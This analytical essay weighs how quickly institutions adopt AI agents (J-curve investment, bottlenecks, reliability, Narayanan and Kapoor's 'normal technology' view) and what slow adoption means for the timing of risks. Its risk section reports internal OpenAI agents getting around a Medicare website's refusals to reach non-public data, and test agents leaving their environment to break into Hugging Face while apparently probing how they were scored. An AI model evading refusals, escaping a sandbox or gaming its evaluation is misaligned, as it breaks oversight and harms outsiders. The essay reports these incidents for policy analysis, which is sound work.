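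The choice of invention date can change the measured lag by decades. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended Comin and Mestieri's work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years between invention and arrival in a country. They put the lag for electric vehicles at 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from the electric cars on American roads around 1900 would add decades, while counting from the first modern mass-produced models would leave a lag of very few years. AI has spread extremely fast if measured from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but hospitals have been slow to adopt it for half a century if the starting point is MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. Neither starting point is wrong, so a claim that AI is spreading faster or slower than electricity did needs to specify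 the start date and what counts as AI.

Newer technologies seem to reach countries sooner, and Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration began long before digital technology. The most recent figures overstate it somewhat. Fink and colleagues put the lag for 4G mobile networks at two years, but they date 4G from 2009 and their data end in 2023, so no country in the sample could have a lag of more than 14 years. Their figures for mobile networks also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people without a phone, so the finding that poorer countries now use 4G more intensively than rich ones is about coverage rather than use.

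Shorter lags of this kind should help AI reach more countries early. They have little bearing on how soon a hospital that can already buy an agent will let it change records. The delays at AT&T and in the factories came after the technology had arrived.

AI also differs in how quickly it changes as it spreads. Metcalfe notes that users and suppliers usually improve an innovation as it diffuses, so later adopters get a better version. These improvements can speed up adoption and raise its ceiling, so adoption need not follow a single logistic curve. Tractors improved over several decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. Frequent releases could shorten the wait for a system worth adopting, though new models also require new tests.

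The strongest argument for faster diffusion is that AI can use networks, computers and phones that people already have. Electrification needed power stations and wires, and television needed transmitters. AI companies avoid much of that cost, which was one of the largest in the earlier cases, and can offer a new agent to millions of customers on the same day. Existing equipment should help office agents spread as it helped chatbots, but it helps much less with driverless trucks or factory robots.

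Organizations still need to redesign their work even when the networks a new technology depends on already exist. By the 1920s many American factories could buy electricity from a nearby power station, but some still ran their machines from overhead shafts. A bank or benefits office with modern computers could be in a similar position with AI agents if its rules still assume that a person reads every file and its records sit in several systems that don't share data.

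## Economic explanations of the delay, and whether agents escape them

A bank with modern computers and old procedures may have good economic reasons to adopt AI agents slowly. Reorganising its work costs money before it earns any. The steps still done by people limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Somebody has to catch the agent's mistakes, and next year's agent may be worth waiting for. More capable agents would weaken some of these reasons much more than others, so people who accept all four can still disagree about how fast AI will spread.

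### Complementary investment

Complementary investment is the spending on data, training, redesign and controls that a technology needs before it yields a return. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this spending at first makes a new technology look worse than it is, and later makes it look better than it is. Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who settle 100,000 claims a year. For one year, ten of them redesign its procedures around AI agents while the other 90 settle 90,000 claims. The next year, all 100 work on claims and settle 115,000. Claims per employee fall by 10% and then rise by 28%, although the lasting improvement is 15%. The ten employees produced something valuable in the first year, but the accounts don't count new procedures as output.

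For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is:

true growth - measured growth = (m - 1) × s × (g_I - g_K)

Here m is the total value, recorded and unrecorded, that firms create for each dollar of recorded investment. The share of recorded investment in output is s, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. If m is 3, s is 2%, and investment grows by 30% a year while capital grows by 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while capital grows by 15%, they overstate it by 0.4 points, so the error first dips and then rises, in the shape of a J.

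The hidden part of the investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of a company's market value. The margin of error runs from about $4 to $20, and well-run companies may both buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons. Even at $4, the computer would be the smaller part of the investment. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting the hidden assets behind software and computer hardware raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. AI's effects at that time were small but growing.

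Some of the early productivity loss is real, not a measurement error. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Among firms that survived the losses, early adopters later grew faster on average. Because that average covers only survivors, it overstates the gains a new adopter should expect. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show whether agents cause the same early losses.

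A second paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Plants with cloud computing and structured management were more likely to use it, but plants that had already been more productive were not. Adoption therefore seems to depend more on this kind of preparation than on general competence.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argues that the US is now moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". He estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to The Decoder, which notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Generative AI's direct time savings are too small to explain the extra 1.3 points. In the Real-Time Population Survey, they rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours in about a year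 and a half, or 0.4 points a year. Even if workers turned all the saved time into output, that would explain less than a third of the extra growth.

Workers can also badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster (described in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND).

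The rest of the growth could come from earlier reorganisation, as Brynjolfsson thinks, or from something unrelated to AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against the optimistic reading, which the Congressional Budget Office began to include in its forecasts in February 2026. Productivity figures alone can hardly refute the J-curve, which predicts weak growth at first and strong growth later. Records of what firms spend on redesign and training would be a better test.

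### Bottlenecks

Suppose a building permit takes 100 days, 40 for drafting documents and 60 for reviews, inspections and waiting. If AI makes the drafting ten times faster, drafting takes four days and the permit still takes 64. Even instant drafting would only cut the permit to 60 days. In general, speeding up a share s of the work by a factor of k leaves 1 - s + s/k of the original time. The share usually matters more than the factor. An agent that made 90 of the 100 days ten times faster would cut the permit to 19 days.

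Faster drafting can make the wait for review longer. If an office can review ten applications a week, and faster drafting raises the number it receives from eight to twelve, its backlog grows by two a week. After ten weeks, a new applicant waits an extra two weeks.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested the idea on software, which goes through clear stages before anyone can use it. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on when more than 100,000 developers started using AI tools. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as a developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

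| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. Together they account for nearly the whole increase in releases, so agents that work alone seem to have added little at this last stage, although they did add commits.

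Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because developers in the same period who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. Developers may adopt a tool at the start of a project, when they have a lot to write and nothing to release, which could bias the comparison. The researchers checked for this kind of bias by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI, and they report that the check supports their results. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may write 50 lines where a person would write ten. The fall from commits to releases is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the fall from the lines-of-code figure of 17.3.

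Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, every unit of AI output needs a fixed amount of human work, and at very high values AI can simply replace people. If the two have equal weight and human effort stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that doubling AI's output raises the combined output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. If the work then passes through a second human stage of the same kind, the 26% gain falls to 10%, and a third stage reduces it to about 5%.

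The equal weights are invented, and nobody has estimated the elasticity for a hospital or a benefits office. If the elasticity is similar there, a process with three sign-offs would gain much less from AI than a process with one. The limit would disappear if agents also did the reviews and people accepted their decisions.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a related limit from a field experiment with more than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly chosen employees received an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Johnston and colleagues summarise the study as finding little evidence of any change in the amount or mix of tasks people did.

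A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but can shorten a meeting only if everyone in it agrees. The experiment shows that giving AI to people one at a time, which is how most chatbots have spread through workplaces, changes their shared work very little at first. It doesn't show what a whole team with the same tool could have changed together, because only individuals received it.

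### Reliability

An agent that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. To succeed in 90% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.5% of steps right. Checking its work and letting it retry a failed step once can help a great deal, but how much depends on the check and the kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
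|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| A check catches 80% of mistakes | 98.8% | 79% |
| A check catches every mistake | 99.75% | 95% |
| A check catches every mistake, but the agent always repeats half of them | 97.4% | 59% |

Automatic tests can do much of this checking for computer code in seconds. A benefit claim may have no such test, so a person has to read it, which creates another bottleneck.

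Mistakes may also cluster. If 5% of case files are unreadable and the agent handles all the others perfectly, its average success per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of cases. An office that knew which files were unreadable could give them to a person and let the agent do the rest. Average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how soon an institution can use an agent.

Similar arithmetic shows why a good demonstration can come years before routine use. METR measures the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task has a 99% chance only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The task length it can complete with 50% reliability would have to double about six times before it had a 99% chance of finishing the 16-hour task.

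Sarma and colleagues report that the range doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that progress may have sped up since. Six doublings would take about three and a half years at that rate, or two years if the range doubled every four months. These figures are rough because real failures don't occur at a constant rate and METR's tasks are mostly technical and easy to score. By these estimates, a hospital could wait years after an agent first manages a task without being unusually cautious.

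### Waiting for a better version

A firm may also delay because AI is improving quickly. Suppose integrating an agent costs 100, and the firm looks five years ahead without discounting later benefits. This year's agent is worth 30 a year, and next year's is worth 45.

| Choice | Total benefit | Total cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never upgrade | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then adopt | 180 | 100 | 80 |
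| Adopt now and upgrade for 10 | 210 | 110 | 100 |
| Adopt now and upgrade for 100 | 210 | 200 | 10 |

A firm does better to adopt now and upgrade later than to wait a year, as long as the upgrade costs less than the 30 that the first agent earns in that year. If upgrades are expensive, faster progress can lengthen the delay. For example, if each year's agent is worth 50% more than the last, a firm that can afford only one integration does best to wait two or three years, for a net gain of 102.5 either way.

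Upgrade costs probably differ a lot between a software company and a hospital. ChatGPT Enterprise customers get new models without integrating them again. A bank or hospital that has to repeat its tests for each new model could have more reason to wait than a software company, even if an agent were equally useful to both.

The example leaves out what a firm learns by starting early, which could make later integrations cheaper. There is also little direct evidence of how many firms are deliberately waiting. In 2021, American manufacturers most often named cost and the lack of a use for AI as barriers to adopting it, according to McElheran and colleagues. Those answers could come from firms waiting for a better version or from firms that never intend to adopt AI.

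### The case that diffusion takes decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict that AI's largest economic effects will take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their reason is that both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that developers of a useful application have to learn from real use, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours, and losing a practice game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took two decades because each version could move to harder roads only after the last one had proved safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor call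 the underlying problem a "capability-reliability gap" and think it also holds back agents that book travel or serve customers.

They also point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. Developers may therefore have to repeat the cycle in each industry, or even each organisation, and privacy rules can stop one hospital's experience from helping the next. On the J-curve view, a firm could in principle buy the missing assets faster by spending more, but on this view some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people have used the system for a while.

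Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain normal in work with serious consequences, and they think it should. They cite as evidence the simple statistical methods that institutions still use for decisions about people, decades after better methods appeared. But simple models often predict people's behaviour about as well as complex ones, which weakens this evidence because institutions may have had little to gain by switching. An agent that could process a claim from start to finish would give them a stronger reason to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some rules for high-risk AI may be too heavy, so not all of the delay would be useful.

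In a reply to critics in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Fewer than 1% of free users used them on a given day until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and began choosing the model automatically. The share then rose to 7%. The episode supports both sides, because most free users had ignored a better model for months, but a change in the product multiplied its use within days.

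In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if someone deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about when such a system will exist, rather than how quickly today's agents are spreading.

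### Whether agents could do their own integration

*Lab vs. Life*, a blog post on the Princeton essay, describes two ways people who expect rapid change might answer it. The first is that companies had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job. The second is that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules might adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else.

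Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the strongest version of the first reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines an agent that joins a company like a remote worker, with its own computer and access to the same messages and files as its colleagues, so the company has little to redesign. Weaker systems take a lot of work to integrate, and he thinks companies may not finish integrating them before such an agent arrives. Its economic effects could then come quite suddenly.

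In the waiting example, Aschenbrenner's agent would cut the integration cost from 100 to perhaps 10. A firm that adopted it immediately and later upgraded for another 10 would net 190, compared with 170 if it waited a year. Either is far better than adopting a system that costs 100 to integrate. Firms may be waiting for this kind of agent, so a long period of slow adoption is weak evidence against a later jump.

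Agents could plausibly take over some complementary investment. They can already write code that connects two systems, and a good one might read thousands of old cases and draft a manual for an office that never had one. But at the US pension office, neither an agent nor a human recruit could open a payroll provider's records or change the payment rules, so even a perfect remote worker wouldn't eliminate the whole delay.

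An institution may also trust a new employee more readily than an agent. An employee comes with references or a licence and can be fired. An employee also makes mistakes one at a time, while copies of an agent, like Waymo's cars, can all make the same mistake on the same day.

Institutions would still need proof that better agents rarely make serious mistakes, although some could get it quickly. An office needs about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that such mistakes occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. The pension office completes that many claims in about a week, but a clinic with ten suitable patients a week would need nearly six years unless it could rely on evidence from elsewhere. Shared tests could therefore shorten the delay for small institutions more than a better model would.

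Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI capability to advance very rapidly but does not expect instant adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he accepts that diffusion is slow and will take years in some places. He therefore allows one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, although he expects AI to be technically able to do most jobs sooner.

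Amodei argues that this delay is only temporary, because startups could connect AI to old companies or, if that failed, replace those companies. His company, Anthropic, sells agents and benefits if customers expect them to spread quickly. His concession about slow adoption is therefore more persuasive than his confidence that startups will overcome it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critical essay, concedes more about timing. It rejects comparisons with the personal computer and electricity, and attributes slow adoption to institutions rather than to AI. But it says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. One can therefore believe that AI is unlike any earlier technology and still expect hospitals to take years to adopt it.

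### New firms built around AI

A new firm can avoid reorganisation by designing its work around AI from the start, as the owner of a new factory could install electric motors without tearing out old shafts. Such firms are often called AI-native. Established firms seem to have a harder time. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the friction is worst for established firms. On GitHub, the newest projects were about three times as likely as the oldest to show traces of agent use.

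But a new firm also has to win customers. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores and measured their use through ratings or downloads. The number of new programs has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in the Google Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months has not risen in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new programs fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra programs may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Either way, cheaper production has not yet let newcomers take much business from existing programs.

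Some AI-native firms have grown extremely fast. Anysphere, which made the programming tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue with a little over 300 employees. Anysphere sells AI to programmers, so its success shows how fast demand for agents can grow in software, but not that a new insurer using agents can take customers from an old one.

Even successful newcomers need time to displace their rivals. Suppose AI-native firms have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 50% a year. They would need more than 11 years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubled every year, they would still need between six and seven years.

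New companies in regulated fields avoid some obstacles but not others. Waymo and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, could design their operations from scratch, but they still had to prove that their systems were safe.

### What each side predicts

People who expect AI agents to take decades to spread and people who expect capable agents to avoid that delay make different predictions about things researchers can already observe.

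| Question | Slow diffusion | Escape from the delay | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better models quickly raise use inside organisations? | No, each has to learn first | Yes, in many at once | ChatGPT Enterprise use sped up among old and new customers together |
| Does faster work lead to much more finished output? | Not until people redesign the later steps | Yes, as agents take over those steps | 2.8 times the commits, 1.3 times the releases |
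| Do agents soon make serious decisions alone? | No, they need long supervision | Yes, once they match people | Supervision continued in Utah, and few uses at UK financial firms were fully autonomous |
| Do new firms take business from slow ones? | Slowly, especially in regulated work | Quickly | More new programs, but no more use of them |

The first row supports the critics of the Princeton essay, as does the rapid spread of Codex among OpenAI's own legal and recruiting staff once a suitable version existed. But Johnston and colleagues argue from the same data that the model's ability can't be all that matters, because people with access to the same model use it in different ways. Access to files, managers' expectations and review arrangements probably explain some of the difference, although the groups also do different jobs.

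The other three rows favour slow diffusion, at least for consequential work with today's agents. They are weaker evidence about the system Aschenbrenner describes, which doesn't exist yet. Sarma and colleagues suspect that current data can't settle the question, because slow integration fits both a technology that will always spread slowly and the early part of a J-curve.

A more useful test is whether the same increase in code leads to more releases with each generation of tools, as it should if agents are starting to escape the bottleneck. For every 100% increase in lines of code, releases rose by about 4% with autocomplete and about 3% with agents working alongside the developer.

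## What the gap implies for the timing of risks

If institutions keep adopting agents slowly, some of AI's risks will arrive later, but others will hardly be delayed. How long a risk is delayed depends mainly on how many people or organisations have to use AI before the harm can happen.

| Risk | Use it requires | Effect of slow uptake by institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as a cyberattack | A few capable users | Little delay, and weaker defences |
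| AI acting against its developer's wishes | One organisation, the developer | Little delay |
| Accidents in critical services | Agents with real authority in those services | Delay |
| Large-scale job loss | Wide and deep use | Delay |
| Dependence on AI to run institutions | Wide and deep use | Delay |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Diffusion here means that a system becomes available to users, which can happen in a day. Misuse requires little more than access, because one person can do damage. Mass unemployment would first require thousands of employers to reorganise their work, so it depends on how much people use AI.

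### Risks that need few users

The years that institutions spend learning to trust agents are a poor guide to when misuse becomes practical. Criminals don't need a security review or a vendor contract. They might also be able to use an agent that fails nine times in ten, which a hospital can't, if failed attempts are cheap and go unnoticed. Ten independent attempts with such an agent would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

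A given level of capability also gets cheaper quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams that can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

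AI systems used inside the company that developed them could become dangerous with even less diffusion. AI laboratories were the first organisations to use agents in almost every department, so a system could pursue goals its developer didn't intend before any bank had bought it. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. Some researchers find this scenario particularly worrying because outsiders would see little of what the systems could do until a company released them.

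People who expect more gradual progress reply that AI will speed up research slightly before it does so dramatically, and that companies will release improved versions along the way. That would give outsiders some warning, but only if companies keep releasing their best systems. The most direct evidence would be records of how much AI research is done by AI, but the laboratories keep these private. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track this in a standard format, and suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

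Slow uptake could still delay these dangers indirectly. AI companies that sell less have less money to train new models. A system that escaped its developer would also have a harder time disrupting a power grid if the operators had never connected AI to the grid's control systems. But this protection is only partial, because an agent can sometimes get into systems whose owners never gave it access.

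### Exposure without adoption

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Assigned to research medical spending, it first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

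The harm was small. The site held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the agent got around the site's refusals of its requests, and the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

About eight weeks passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours and confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived. Most of the delay was therefore at OpenAI. A faster response from Services Australia would have saved a few days, but better monitoring of its own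 systems could have caught the AI agent in June.

In July, OpenAI agents under test left their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* mentions the earlier disclosure of this attack. METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

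Neither organisation had adopted the agents that broke into it. An office that still processes every claim by hand can be exposed to agents if it has a website, so its adoption rate is a poor measure of its risk. OpenAI was running the agents itself in both cases, which shows that agents used inside a developer can harm outsiders. The cases don't show that such agents could do catastrophic damage.

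In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it plans to create a regulator to enforce safety standards for companies with the most advanced AI, including rapid notification of incidents. Most of this doesn't exist yet, and the review recommended only that the government "consider" making incident reporting mandatory, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

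A separate parliamentary inquiry proposed putting independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory reporting. The company also introduced monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

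It is unclear whether the breach broke Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that it didn't, while ABC News calls the question open. The federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

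### Slow repair of known flaws

Many attacks use flaws for which a fix already exists. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that, after a fix was released, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of their critical flaws of a kind attackers were already exploiting. About 8% were still unrepaired after a year. Mass exploitation of such flaws began after a median of five days.

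AI may shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. HeadTopics reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The claim was unsourced, and Verizon's five-day figure suggests that much of any fall happened before today's agents existed. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a smaller change, from days to hours.

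Faster attacks matter most to organisations that used to repair flaws in time. If attacks begin after five days, an organisation that takes 55 days to repair a flaw is exposed for 50. If they begin after ten hours, its exposure rises by only 9%, to nearly 55 days. But an organisation that takes three days used to be safe and is now exposed for more than two and a half days. For the slowest organisations, the bigger change may be that more people can carry out an attack, or that AI finds more flaws than their staff can repair.

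The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Its 2026 tests showed faster progress. Even at the slower rate, the length nearly triples in a year, so AI that can't exploit a flaw when the fix is released may be able to do so before every organisation has installed the fix. Success on a test is weaker evidence of what AI could do on a real network, where staff may notice the intruder and shut it out.

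Organisations are slow to repair flaws for some of the same reasons they are slow to adopt AI. A fix can break an old program, and a hospital can't easily restart a scanner that patients are waiting for. The WannaCry attack did not involve AI, but it shows the harm that a two-month delay in repairs can do. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and 59 days later the attack used that flaw and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England.

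The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, official advice to Australian agencies, warns that advanced AI makes known flaws and legacy systems more dangerous. Cyber Daily reports similar advice from the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept brief outages and the occasional faulty fix in return for faster repairs. This makes sense for most websites but is harder to justify for a hospital's records system.

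AI developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected software companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release generally, so they could find flaws in their own products and in widely used open-source software. The Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in the country.

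Early access helps a program's maker write a fix, but customers still have to install it. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. If hospitals and utilities take 55 days to install half the fixes, writing them even faster would barely help. iTnews reports that the Australian government told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. That is encouraging for slow adopters of AI, but they still have to do the basic repairs that many have neglected for years.

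### Accidents and job loss

AI can cause accidents in critical services only after institutions give it some authority, so slow uptake delays these accidents. It may also reduce their total number if agents improve in the meantime. Suppose 50 hospitals each use an agent on 10,000 cases, and it makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, for a total of 500 serious mistakes. If 500 hospitals instead wait for an agent that makes such a mistake in one case out of 10,000, and each uses it on 10,000 cases, the total is still 500, but ten times as many patients get whatever benefit the agent offers.

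Faulty software can cause widespread disruption even if few organisations use it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft said this was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world because many of them used CrowdStrike. Low average use of agents would offer little protection if most of the users were hospitals or banks that relied on the same model.

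For job loss, how fast AI spreads can matter as much as how far it spreads. Suppose AI eventually removes 10% of an industry's clerical jobs, and 3% of clerical workers retire or leave each year. Over ten years, employers could make the cut by not replacing some of the people who leave. Over two years, they would have to cut 5% of the jobs each year, so they would have to lay some workers off. Slow uptake would spare current workers in this example, but young people looking for a first job would still find fewer openings.

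### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would require no attack or sudden takeover. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over most of that work, institutions could keep functioning while responding less and less to what people want.

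The losses could also reinforce one another. A company that earned most of its money through AI could spend some of it lobbying for rules that favoured more AI, and a government that relied on taxing that company would have less reason to listen to workers. Each step might seem sensible to the people who took it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison supports their worry but also shows that the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway remained a strong democracy after finding oil, probably in part because its institutions were already strong.

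A lot depends on whether voting and law can protect people who no longer have economic bargaining power. Children and pensioners benefit from laws although most of them don't work, which is one reason to think such protection is possible. But people who work vote for those laws, so this doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody had bargaining power. AI might also strengthen citizens, for example by helping them appeal against official decisions.

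Most of this risk grows with institutional adoption, because an institution can't stop needing people until someone puts AI in charge of real work. How much work AI is in charge of is therefore a better warning sign than how many people use it. A benefits office still depends on its clerks when they all use a chatbot, but it may depend on them very little once agents decide the claims and clerks approve 200 an hour. Its records would still show that a person made every decision. US agencies can already avoid some safeguards by arguing that a person makes the final decision.

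A better test would be whether the office could still do its work if it switched the AI off for a week. Official advice for operators of industrial control systems is to keep a way to run their plants without AI, and offices could practise working without it too. This would become more difficult as experienced staff left, which is one reason dependence could be hard to reverse.

People already get advice, company and news from chatbots without any institution having to adopt them first. If AI weakens human influence partly by shaping what people believe, that cultural effect could be well advanced while hospitals and ministries are still running pilots.

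### What delay can buy

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping utilities improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and building better systems to detect disease.

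Toner argues that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading would fail. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more and more people and become steadily more invasive. But she supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a time, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that preparation can start sooner.

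The adaptation buffer is different from the delay in institutional adoption, and a long delay can leave an institution unprotected when the buffer ends. Suppose a capability becomes widely available 18 months after it first appears. A utility that needs 12 months to replace its exposed systems finishes in time, but one that needs 30 months is unprotected for a year. The second utility's slow procurement doesn't lengthen its buffer, because attackers can use the capability before the utility has replaced its systems.

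A delay in adoption is more useful for the risks that depend on institutions, because it gives legislators time to write rules and workers time to retrain. Bernardi and colleagues group preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against the first harm, or remedy its effects. To prepare for attacks on infrastructure, a country might improve its detection of intruders, share information about threats and keep spare equipment for quick repairs. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have shown that each would work.

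Institutions have to use the delay to make such preparations. A hospital can learn how its agent fails by running a small, supervised trial for two years, but it learns almost nothing if it spends those years waiting for a contract. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

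### Sudden catch-up

Delay might also make later change more sudden. If AI keeps improving while institutions use little of it, the capability overhang grows, and some event may later lead institutions to adopt much of the unused capability at once. Telehealth in the United States followed this pattern before the current AI boom. Doctors had been able to see patients by video for years, but payment rules limited the practice. After the government relaxed those rules in the pandemic, Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department.

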